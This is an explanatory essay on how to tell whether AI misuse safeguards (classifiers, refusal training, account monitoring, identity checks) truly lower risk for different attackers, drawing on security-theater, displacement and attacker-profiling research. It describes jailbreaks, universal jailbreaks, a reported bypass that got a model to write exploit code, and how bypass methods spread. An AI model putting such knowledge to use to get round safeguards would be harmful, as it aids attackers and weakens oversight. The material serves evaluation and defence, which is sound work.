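# How to tell whether AI misuse safeguards reduce risk or only reassure, for different kinds of attacker

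## What misuse safeguards do and what it means for one to work

Misuse safeguards stop or hinder people from using an AI model to cause harm. The harms that worry developers most are cyberattacks and biological, chemical and other weapons. Safeguards range from training a model to decline certain requests to checking who a customer is. Developers often describe a safeguard's performance with a percentage, such as the share of harmful requests it blocks. But a safeguard that blocks 99% of them can reduce risk a lot or almost not at all.

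A case from June 2026 shows how much the two can differ. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a prompting technique that got past the model's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the post that announced the model's return, a newly trained filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

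That figure covers only one technique, not all harmful requests to Fable 5. Anthropic also reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic reasonably used this comparison to argue that the bypass was minor, but the same reasoning applies to the fix. If an attacker can get the same help from several other models, blocking it in Fable 5 can't lower the risk by much. The new filter also inconveniences legitimate users by flagging more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

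### The layers

Developers usually combine several safeguards. They can start by filtering the training data so that the model never learns, for example, the virology that a weapon-maker would want. In the experiments in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering sharply reduced what language models knew about topics used as proxies for bioweapons knowledge and left their general knowledge intact. Later, developers can use refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

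Classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block exchanges that look dangerous. Running a powerful classifier on every conversation is expensive. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a cheaper system, in which a probe checks the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. Together, the probe and classifier add about 1% to computing costs.

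Monitoring means tracking accounts over time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, bans it if they continue, and has a person review the worst cases and report them to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to open another account. Restricted access goes further by limiting the riskiest version of a model to vetted customers. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

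Classifiers, bans and identity checks work only if the attacker has to go through the developer. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model on their own machines without classifiers or monitoring. Protecting the weights from theft is therefore another layer of safeguards, although the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* leaves theft out of its scope.

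The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download it. Users can then train the refusals away, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that nobody can recall the weights. The only safeguards that remain with the model are those the developer built into it before release. Of these, data filtering looks the hardest to undo. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which undoing it through retraining took orders of magnitude more computing power.

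Developers stack layers of safeguards so that one can stop a request that another misses, an approach they call defence in depth. This depends on the layers failing independently. If the same trick gets past both the refusal training and the classifiers, the second layer has added little.

### Getting past them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Developers employ red teams to attack the system and find its weaknesses before someone else does.

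Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks, which work across most harmful requests in a domain, because serious harm tends to take many steps and a broad technique is more likely to cover them all. Researchers disagree about how broad a jailbreak must be to count as universal. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal when its attack success rate is above 75% in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Clymer and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the technique must turn any question into a prompt that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give. Fewer jailbreaks meet the stricter definition, so a developer who reports "no universal jailbreaks" under it has claimed less than one who reports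 the same under the 75% rule.

### Three things "it works" can mean

Someone who calls a safeguard effective may mean that it blocks harmful requests, that it makes attacks harder or more expensive, or that it lowers expected harm. People often confuse these claims, but evidence for one doesn't establish the next.

Blocking is the easiest to show. A tester sends a fixed set of harmful prompts and counts how many get a harmful answer. The result depends on which prompts are chosen and how readily the safeguard blocks anything, since a filter that blocked every request would score 100%. To judge a filter, a reader therefore needs to know how many harmless requests it blocks as well as its block rate on harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for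 earlier models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company later adjusted its biology classifier to trigger on far fewer harmless questions.

Showing that a safeguard makes misuse harder requires testers who are really trying to beat it. An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Account bans matter because they make retrying harder. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats resistance to jailbreaks as a separate property from ordinary safety performance because two systems with similar scores on plain harmful prompts may differ substantially in how easily an attacker can bypass them.

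In July 2026, a toolkit from Timm and colleagues could find a universal jailbreak for about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it found none on Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimated cost varied more than a hundredfold across the models. The researchers tested fixed techniques, largely from public sources, and left out methods that adapt to a particular model during an attack. Finding no jailbreak therefore means that common attacks failed, and a more inventive attacker might still succeed.

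Showing that a model is very hard to jailbreak doesn't establish that its safeguards have reduced expected harm. Attackers can use whichever capable model has the weakest defences, as Timm and colleagues warn. They may not need a model at all, or their main obstacle may be one that AI can't help with. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, points out that harming the public often takes a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them. Controls on physical materials may affect the risk more than anything the developer does.

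Anthropic's draft scheme for grading jailbreaks includes a hypothetical about Log4Shell, a real software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw at that time, when (the example assumes) no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero if it got a present-day model to find the flaw, because the flaw is now public and every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the attacker can now get the result elsewhere. Testing the safeguard alone would not reveal that difference.

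Evidence about harm is the hardest to get. Bengio and colleagues list as a key challenge for policymakers the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses.

### Risk reduction as a difference between two worlds

NIST defines misuse risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its size. The risk reduction from a safeguard is then the difference between the risk without it and the risk with it, given the same model and the same attackers. Only one of these situations can occur, so someone has to estimate the risk in the other.

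A safeguard can at best reduce risk to what it would be if the model had never been released. If attackers would succeed once a year without the model, even a perfect safeguard on it leaves one success a year. A safeguard can remove only the model's uplift, which is how much the model raises an attacker's chance of causing harm, or cuts the cost, compared with not having it. Clymer and colleagues therefore estimate the risk with the safeguarded model, subtract the risk with no model, and ask whether the difference is small enough to accept.

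For any one kind of attacker, the answer depends on four quantities, along with the damage that each successful attack does:

1. how many such attackers there are, and how often they try;
2. what they can do without the model;
3. what a bypass costs them in money, time and skill;
4. what the bypass gives them once they have it.

An example with invented numbers shows how these interact. Suppose 1,000 casual attackers and 10 skilled ones each make one attempt a year. Suppose also that an attacker who bypasses the safeguards gets as much help as the model could give without them, and that anyone who fails to bypass them continues the attempt without the model.

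| | Casual attackers | Skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of success without the model | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance of success with the model | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Share who can afford and find a bypass | 1 in 1,000 | 9 in 10 |
| Expected successes, model without safeguard | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Expected successes, model with safeguard | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Expected successes, no model | 0.1 | 1.0 |

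This safeguard stops 1,000 of the 1,010 attackers, or 99%. Expected successes fall by a third, from 3.0 a year to 2.0. Almost all of that reduction comes from the casual group, where the safeguard removes nearly all the risk the model added. Among skilled attackers, the risk falls by only 5%. If each skilled attack did ten times the damage of a casual one, total expected harm would fall by about 9%.

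The safeguard's benefit would change with different inputs. If a bypassed model gives worse help than an unguarded one, the safeguard does more good than the table shows. If a rival company offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, both groups could do just as well without this model, and the safeguard would then have no benefit, even though it would still block the same 99%.

Stopping casual attackers matters because they are numerous and can do serious harm. Timm and colleagues note that lone actors have already used AI models to plan mass shootings and bombings. Casual attackers also have the fewest alternatives. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the release of a powerful AI system to several groups at once. When access is easy, opportunistic attackers gain close to the system's full uplift, because they have little chance of getting a comparable capability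 by other means. Sophisticated attackers gain less from release, because many of them would soon have found a substitute anyway. In this model, default safeguards keep some value even on open weights, because they can deter opportunists even though sophisticated attackers remove them. Commey assumes this pattern and doesn't measure it, but it seems a reasonable guess that someone acting on impulse, with no technical skill, will often give up when the first model refuses.

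A safeguard that stops only casual users can be well worth having, but presenting it as protection against everyone turns it into what critics of airport screening called "security theater". The AI Security Institute recommends that developers name the attackers they have in mind when they state what a safeguard must do. For example, Clymer and colleagues' argument covers novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They require the developer to show separately that the model doesn't add serious risk by helping anyone else.

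## Why visible protection can pass for risk reduction

The security writer Bruce Schneier uses "security theater" to mean measures that mainly make people feel safer. He treats security as both a reality and a feeling. The reality depends on how likely each harm is and how much a countermeasure reduces it, while the feeling depends on how people react to the danger and the countermeasure. People can feel more or less safe than they are.

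*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes a maternity ward that put electronic bracelets on newborns' ankles, which set off an alarm if anyone carried a baby through the ward's doors. The United States had seen about 233 infant abductions in 22 years, with about 4 million births a year, so a baby's chance of abduction was about 1 in 375,000. The infant mortality rate was 1 in 145. Schneier concludes that the hospital used the bracelets mostly to reassure mothers. He approves, because the mothers were more afraid than the facts warranted and a cheap bracelet brought their fear closer to the actual risk. He defends tamper-resistant medicine packaging on the same grounds, although a poisoner with a syringe can get through the seal.

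Security theater does harm when it makes people feel safer than they are, because they stop asking for real protection. Schneier thinks politicians and companies usually use it this way. His defence of the bracelets also depends on an abduction rate that can be compared with the mothers' fears. Nobody has a comparable figure for biological attacks planned with an AI model, so a developer can't justify a safeguard that only reassures by saying the public worries too much.

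A security measure can work as designed and still do little to reduce risk. For two years the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, confiscated cigarette lighters in response to a failed shoe bombing. Its chief, Kip Hawley, dropped the ban in 2007 and called it "security theater". Finding every lighter would have made little difference because a bomber could use small batteries instead, as Hawley had noted (*Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong*, 2007).

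### Why governments and companies favour what outsiders can see

Schneier's explanation for theater, in a passage quoted by Mother Jones (2009), is that frightened people need their leaders to do something. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita offers an explanation that doesn't depend on fear. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, models a game between voters, a government and a terrorist organisation. It goes roughly like this:

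1. The government can spend on measures that voters see, each of which protects against one tactic, or on measures that voters don't see, which work against terrorism in general. Airport screening is an example of a visible measure, and infiltrating a terrorist group is an example of a hidden one.
2. The government's priorities differ from the voters'. It would rather keep some of the money for other purposes.
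3. Voters can't check the hidden work, so they reward the government for the protection they can see.
4. Terrorists respond to the defences by switching to a different kind of attack.

The government therefore spends more on visible measures than it would if it were trying to maximise security. An example with invented numbers shows how this can let more attacks succeed. Suppose a group plans ten attacks on planes, and the government can afford either screening or intelligence work. Screening would stop eight, but the group would carry out six of those on trains instead, so screening would prevent only two attacks overall. Intelligence work would prevent four, whatever the target.

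| | Attacks on planes | Attacks on trains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Screening | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Intelligence work | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Screening cuts attacks on planes by 80%, and the government can point to the scanners. Intelligence work prevents twice as many attacks overall, but a government that chose it would have little to show voters. Voters who favor the scanners in this example are judging reasonably from the only evidence they have.

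Much of this also applies to an AI developer facing customers and regulators. Outsiders can see a model refuse a request and can read a published block rate, but they can't easily see how many people investigate suspicious accounts or how well they do it. Visible fixes also tend to be specific to one tactic. Anthropic trained Fable 5's new filter to block Amazon's technique, whereas a competent investigator could catch someone whatever technique they used. The developer's priorities also differ from the public's, because it pays for the safeguards while other people would suffer most of the harm.

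A company has worse incentives than a government when attackers switch targets. Terrorists who switch from planes to trains are still attacking the government's own citizens, so the government still has a reason to care. But when an attacker switches to a rival's model, the first developer no longer has to deal with them, and its misuse figures improve.

Two of the assumptions fit less well. Regulators, unlike ordinary voters, can demand confidential records. Customers also dislike safeguards that interrupt legitimate work, so they may push a developer towards too little visible protection. So we shouldn't expect developers to overspend on everything outsiders can see. The model applies best to measures that look good in a report and that paying customers rarely notice. Checking even this prediction would require knowing how developers divide their safety budgets.

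### Buyers who can't tell good security from bad

Competition can fail to solve the problem if customers can't tell which developer has the best protection. The economist George Akerlof explained this kind of failure in 1970, using the market for used cars. Suppose half the cars on sale are worth $10,000 and half are worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer will offer about $7,000, the average. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so they leave the market. Once buyers notice that only the bad cars are left, they offer less.

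Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, who study the economics of security, applied this argument to software. Most buyers can't tell secure software from insecure software, so they won't pay extra for it. A company that spends heavily on security has higher costs than its rivals but can't charge more. It does better by spending the money on features buyers can judge.

A bank that buys access to an AI model has little reason of its own to care whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon, whereas someone who buys a used car wants a good one. Giving customers better information about misuse safeguards would therefore have a limited effect. Regulators and insurers have more use for that information, and independent tests that run the same attacks on several companies' models, as Timm and colleagues did, let them compare the results.

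### Claims that no event can refute

Suppose a developer says its classifiers are necessary to prevent a biological attack, and a year passes without one. The classifiers may have prevented one, or perhaps nobody tried, or someone tried and failed in the laboratory. If an attack does happen, the developer can say it needs stronger classifiers, so no outcome would show the original claim was wrong.

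Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, shows that no observation can refute a claim that a security measure is necessary. To refute "every secure system has feature X", someone would have to find a secure system without X. But nobody can observe that a system is secure, only that nothing bad has happened to it yet. Herley had used a six-character, lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure, because someone might still guess it.

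By contrast, one successful attack refutes the claim that a measure is *sufficient*. New attacks therefore justify new defences, while the old ones stay because no observation counts against them. Herley's example of the result is the advice to use a different password for every account. Following it for 100 accounts, with random passwords of moderate strength, would mean memorising 4,525 random bits, about as hard as learning the first 1,362 digits of pi. No one can say which measures matter most, either. In a survey Herley cites, 231 security experts differed widely on the importance of various pieces of advice to ordinary users.

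A more modest claim, that a measure *improves* security, runs into trouble too. The natural test is to compare people who use the measure with people who don't. If the two groups fare equally well, a defender of the measure still has three replies:

- The measure is a backup. Passengers on a ship with lifeboats fare no better than passengers on a ship without them, unless the ship sinks.
- Attackers currently have an easier way in, but they may not always have one.
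- The attack is too rare for the comparison to detect a difference. If it hits one user in a million each year, researchers might have to follow millions of people for several years.

Each of these can be true, but accepting all of them regardless of the data makes the claim impossible to test. Defining security as something easier to measure doesn't help. If security means surviving guesses, a password that survives more guesses is "more secure", but its owner may not suffer fewer break-ins. Similarly, a safeguard's block rate doesn't show whether it reduces risk.

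Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference, so that finding no difference under those conditions would count against it. The conditions have to be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because a defender can always say that the attackers so far weren't motivated enough.

Developers can apply this standard to catastrophes, without waiting for a series of biological attacks to show whether classifiers work, by making refutable claims about the steps leading up to an attack. For example, a red team could disprove the claim that "a novice with $30,000 and three months can't get past our safeguards." Concluding that the safeguards would reduce attacks requires further assumptions about what novices would do with the answers, and the developer should state those separately. Herley also says that an untestable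 measure may still be useful, but its users never find out whether it is.

### Where the blocked attackers go

A measure that demonstrably protects its owner may still leave the total amount of crime unchanged. A thief who sees a steering-wheel lock such as the Club through a car window can take the next car instead. Crooked Timber's *Lojack as a collective good* (2004) describes this as shifting the risk to the neighbour's car, and criminologists call it displacement. Counting thefts only among cars with locks would therefore badly overstate the benefit to car owners as a whole.

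Lojack, by contrast, is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car, with no sticker to warn thieves. Police switch it on remotely after the owner reports a theft. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied its effect on crime in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998). Lojack needed the cooperation of local police, so it reached different places at different times, starting with Massachusetts in 1986 and covering 12 markets by the end of 1994. They could therefore compare cities with and without the system. According to *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study, the data covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, and included local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population.

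Auto theft fell sharply where Lojack was available while other crime rates barely changed, so a general fall in crime is a less likely explanation. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the working paper, reports an estimate of one fewer theft a year in central cities for every three Lojacks installed. A typical car's chance of being stolen in a given year was far below one in three, so nearly all the benefit must have gone to other people. Ayres and Levitt put the owner's share at less than 10%.

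Thieves couldn't tell which cars had a Lojack tracking device, so every car became riskier to steal. Police could also follow a signal to a "chop shop", where criminals take stolen cars apart to sell the parts. Lojack led police to break up 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone. The lecture slides show that this can work even when few cars have the device. If 3% of cars have one, a shop that handles 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one tracked car (1 − 0.97^50). At 100 cars a year, the chance is 95%.

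The same device had a different effect in Mexico, where thieves knew which cars had it. Ford installed Lojack in certain models in four states, and its dealers advertised this. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' theft reports from 1999 to 2004 to compare theft rates before and after each introduction. The protected cars' risk of theft fell by 48%, which meant about 119 fewer thefts a year. But thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without Lojack, so 18% of the prevented thefts had moved to those states. Thefts of other models did not clearly increase, probably because many thieves were supplying a market for particular parts.

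Displacement can be real and still leave a large net benefit, here about 97 fewer thefts a year. It's also hard to measure. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), an earlier draft, had concluded that most of the prevented thefts moved to neighbouring states. Assuming that blocked attackers all go elsewhere, or that they all give up, is therefore a guess.

In the American version of Lojack, thieves could know that the system existed but not which cars had it. Similarly, an AI developer can announce that it investigates accounts and reports some users to the police without revealing what triggers an investigation. This should work best against people who misuse models repeatedly, such as a fraud ring with hundreds of accounts, just as a chop shop's risk rises with every car it takes. A person planning one attack is more like someone who steals a single car. If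 3% of cars have trackers, that thief has only a 3% chance of picking one.

### Testing the checkpoint

Airport screening is a highly visible form of security, and US government auditors have tested it by trying to smuggle things through. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got fake weapons past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts (96%), a figure repeated in *TSA Failures Point to Need for Private Airport Security* (Inserra, 2015). The official results are classified, so the figure comes from press reports.

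John Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the tests, said the testers were ordinary auditors with no specialised background (The Washington Times, 2015). He was contradicting Homeland Security officials, who had suggested that the testers were experts at evading security and that the tests therefore didn't reflect real conditions. If auditors can get through, trained attackers presumably can too.

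The auditors tested the whole checkpoint in working conditions rather than each part separately. Roth's November testimony to Congress, *TSA* (2015), described consistent results at eight airports, with failures in the technology, the procedures and the staff's performance. Some layers of security were "simply missing", which a laboratory test of a scanner wouldn't have shown. Tests of checked-baggage screening in 2014 found no improvement since 2009, despite an investment of more than $550 million.

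Screening that fails 96% of auditors' tests may still prevent more than 4% of attacks. Unlike an auditor, a terrorist who gets caught goes to prison, so some would-be attackers may stay away because they believe the checkpoint works, even if it would rarely stop them. This deterrent is weaker for an AI model, because an attacker can often test a safeguard from home, many times, at little personal risk. Account bans and reports to the police raise that risk, but only if the developer can connect the attempts to a person.

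### Where simple barriers do work

Visible or easily beaten protection can still be useful. Most internet users have weak defences, yet most come to no harm in a given year. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue that this is because a criminal who attacks people in bulk needs the attack to be profitable on average. Knowing a pet's name might get a thief into one person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's pets would cost more than the thief could expect to steal, so even a small obstacle can make a bulk attack unprofitable.

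Car immobilisers are good evidence that cheap barriers can reduce crime. From 1998, the European Union required every new car to have an electronic immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the right key. The economists van Ours and Vollaard estimate in *The Engine Immobilizer* that the device cut the probability of car theft in the Netherlands by about 50% on average between 1995 and 2008. Thieves knew that new cars had it, but because the rule covered every manufacturer, they couldn't avoid it by choosing a different brand of new car.

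The argument applies to AI misuse when attackers are numerous, each success is worth little and almost any victim will do, as in much online fraud. It applies less well to an attacker who wants one particular result and will keep trying, since a single success may be enough. AI could also weaken the argument where it used to be strongest, because an obstacle that worked by wasting criminals' time stops working if a model can easily look up a million pet names.

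### Putting a safeguard to the test

Suppose a developer starts to check identity documents before it lets customers use a model for advanced biology. It says that the checks make misuse less likely. These arguments suggest five questions to ask:

1. *What result would show that the checks don't work?* The developer might predict that banned users will return half as often within six months, and introduce the checks in some countries before others. If banned users return equally often in both groups, the prediction has failed.
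2. *Who has tried to beat the checks, and under what conditions?* Testers should attack the whole system as customers encounter it, including the staff who handle appeals. They should have the skills and money of the attackers whom the developer hopes to stop.
3. *What happens to the people it turns away?* Some will give up, some will borrow a colleague's account and some will use another company's model. A fall in misuse on the developer's own service can't distinguish between them.
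4. *Would the developer still choose the checks if nobody outside could see them?* The same money might pay for more investigators. If the developer has never compared the two, it may have chosen the checks because they're easy to show to a regulator.
5. *Can anyone outside the company verify the answers?* An outside auditor could inspect a sample of rejected applications and the records of returning users without publishing details that would help attackers.

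## Stating which attacker the safeguard is meant to stop

Suppose some students try to beat a safeguard for an afternoon and fail, a professional red team gets through after two weeks, and an intelligence agency gets through in a day. A developer who had seen only the students' result could call the safeguard "robust to misuse", and nobody could say the claim was false, because it doesn't specify whose misuse. To make the claim testable, the developer has to say what the attacker knows, what they can spend and how long they will keep trying.

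The number of attempts an evaluation should allow depends on the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, asks whether it should be five tries at a task or a hundred. Someone acting on impulse might give up after five, while a funded group could automate thousands.

Leaving the attacker out also makes results hard to compare. If one company measures how much its model helps biology students and another measures how much its model helps postdoctoral researchers, the two figures have different baselines. Zhang compares this to the agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social record. Six major agencies each chose what to measure, and the correlations between their ratings ranged from only 0.38 to 0.71. Developers can disagree about which attackers matter most, but they need to describe those attackers in terms that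 let outsiders see the disagreement.

### RAND's five levels

The most widely used scale of attackers comes from computer security. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND ranked the operations that might try to steal a model from its developer. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reuse the same five "operational capacity" levels for the theft of research ideas:

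- **OC1, amateur attempts:** one person with limited professional expertise in security, several days and up to $1,000.
- **OC2, professional opportunistic efforts:** one broadly capable security professional, several weeks and up to $10,000.
- **OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders:** ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. This level also includes employees with few resources but a lot of access.
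- **OC4, standard operations by leading state agencies:** 100 people with varied skills, a year and up to $10 million, plus state help such as legal cover.
- **OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states:** 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, several years and up to $1 billion.

RAND defines a system's security level by the attackers it can probably stop, so a company that claims security level 3 is claiming protection against OC3. RAND argues for fixed levels because organisations that set their own requirements can end up with wildly different ideas of good security. Such differences may be acceptable when a company mostly bears its own losses, but they are a problem when the harm would fall on other people, as with AI misuse.

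The levels describe operations rather than people. An experienced hacker who sends the same crude attack to thousands of targets is running an OC1 operation. The budgets can also mislead at the top of the scale. States reuse their tools, so a single attack may cost a state much less than it would cost someone starting from nothing.

This scale fits misuse less well than theft. Even an OC1 attacker has some professional security expertise, which most people who ask a chatbot for something dangerous lack. RAND put gangs and insiders together at OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment, but an employee with access to an unguarded model doesn't need a jailbreak. Money, time and staff also rise together from level to level, so a lone microbiologist with a university laboratory and $500 has no obvious place on the scale.

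### Six attributes instead of one ladder

Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University, deals with that last problem by scoring each attacker separately on six attributes:

- **Technical sophistication:** skill with AI systems, from prompting a model through an ordinary interface to altering its weights and making new breakthroughs.
- **Prior domain knowledge:** what the attacker already knows about, say, biology or hacking, without any help from AI.
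- **Organisational capacity:** from one person or a small cluster to an institution with at least 100 members.
- **Operational infrastructure:** from things anyone can get to large facilities such as high-containment laboratories.
- **Financial capacity:** from under $1,000 to over $10 million.
- **Time horizon:** from less than a day to more than six months, including preparation.

Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five. The money tiers have fairly concrete evidence behind them. Zhang cites an analysis of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. The time tiers have weaker support. The terrorism data include usable timings for only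 272 of 1,360 cases, and the cyber data measure how long intruders stay in a network before detection rather than how long they plan. Zhang treats both as rough proxies.

Two of Zhang's examples show why the attributes should stay separate. One is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone, knows microbiology, has access to a shared laboratory and has been planning for months with very little money. The other is a criminal group of five people with better AI skills and more money, but less knowledge of their targets and only a few days. Both might be described as "moderately capable", but they call for different tests. The researcher already has the textbook knowledge, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps such a person plan, with trained biologists as participants. For the criminals, the better test is whether the model fills gaps in their knowledge over several sessions.

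Scoring attackers this way still takes judgement. Zhang places the researcher in the second tier of technical sophistication, which means running one's own models, but describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots. Two evaluators could easily score that person differently, and Zhang doesn't test how often evaluators would agree.

### What developers have written down

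Zhang also collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies as of April 21, 2026. The policies covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Magic, which builds AI for programming, gave one of the most detailed descriptions. Its attacker has the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate and spends three months and $1 million on computing. A tester could recruit someone with those skills and set the budget to match.

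Microsoft described a "low-skilled actor" in its section on cyberattacks, which leaves a tester to decide what low skill means. Anthropic described several possible weapon-makers, from people with undergraduate science degrees to well-resourced teams, but no cyberattackers. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either weapons or cyberattacks. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not made this kind of disclosure, although they most need to think about attackers in advance because they can't withdraw a model after release.

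Some developers describe attackers only vaguely but still promise realistic tests. Meta, for example, says it tries to model "competent, incentivized adversaries". Zhang objects that a test can only be realistic for a particular attacker. An afternoon of simple prompting might imitate a bored teenager fairly well but a criminal gang very poorly.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds. One of these, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, came out in May 2026, after Zhang's survey. Its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons covers help to "novice actors", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the matching tier for cyberattacks covers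 help to "small organizations". The framework doesn't specify a budget or deadline for either group.

OpenAI defines its highest cyber tier without mentioning an attacker. A model reaches the tier by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI uses nearly the same definition for the "Critical" threshold in its older Preparedness Framework. *Path to Astra* announced in September that OpenAI's Astra model had become the first to meet that threshold. The company was by then preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

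A definition of what a model can do by itself can reasonably leave out the attacker, but the developer still has to say who it expects the model's safeguards to keep out. This is especially important if the model can do the skilled work, because then anyone who gets past the safeguards could be dangerous.

### Knowing biology and knowing how to jailbreak

"Novice" and "expert" are ambiguous because misusing a guarded model can take two kinds of skill, one for getting the model to answer and one for using the answer. A trained biologist may not know how to get past a classifier, and a teenager who gets past classifiers for fun may not be able to grow bacteria. OpenAI's definition of a novice covers technical background but doesn't specify skill at jailbreaking.

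Zhang's taxonomy usefully separates knowledge of the harmful subject from skill with AI, but its scale of AI skill is too coarse for this purpose. Someone who has spent a year learning to jailbreak chatbots and someone who first used one yesterday could both count as "Basic", because both work through an ordinary interface. The higher tiers are for people who run, build around or retrain models. Those distinctions matter a great deal for open-weight models, Zhang's main concern. For a model that people can reach only through its developer, the developer should state the attacker's jailbreaking skill separately.

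The attacker a safeguard is meant to stop affects who should test it. A team of biologists might fail to get any harmful answers and conclude that the safeguard is strong, even though a hobbyist jailbreaker would have beaten it in an hour. A team of jailbreakers might get plenty of answers but be unable to tell which are wrong. To imitate an attacker with both skills, a developer needs both kinds of people on the same team.

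Money raises the same problem. A budget of $30,000 could pay for laboratory equipment, thousands of automated jailbreak attempts, or someone else's help. Zhang counts the ability to buy exploits and outside services as part of an attacker's financial capacity. An attacker with money may therefore not need to be good at jailbreaking. A test that gives novices a budget but forbids them to hire anyone will make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

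### Why a method doesn't stay with experts

Finding a jailbreak can take much more skill than using one. Once an expert has found one, it can reach other people in several ways. The expert might publish it, perhaps to embarrass the developer or get the flaw fixed. They might sell it, or sell access to an account where it already works. Someone might also build it into a program that runs the attack automatically, as Timm and colleagues did with largely public techniques.

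This has happened in computer security with far more advanced tools. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. About a month later, a worm called WannaCry used one of them to spread around the world, disrupting hospitals in Britain. The people who launched the worm didn't have to discover the flaw it exploited.

Methods don't always spread that quickly, though. Someone who wants to keep using a jailbreak has reason to keep it secret, because the developer will try to block it once it is public. RAND gives many examples of states developing new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. Some jailbreaks may also need an expert's judgement each time they are used, which makes them harder to pass on.

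The claim that "only experts can get through" a safeguard could mean that only experts can *find* a way through, or that only experts can *use* one. Red-team results usually bear on the first meaning, but protection against casual users depends on whether they can use a method someone else found. A developer could test this by giving its red team's best method to novices and seeing how many can make it work. It should also measure how long it takes to notice and block a method that has started to circulate. The AI Security Institute recommends reassessing safeguards regularly because new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that was strong enough at launch.

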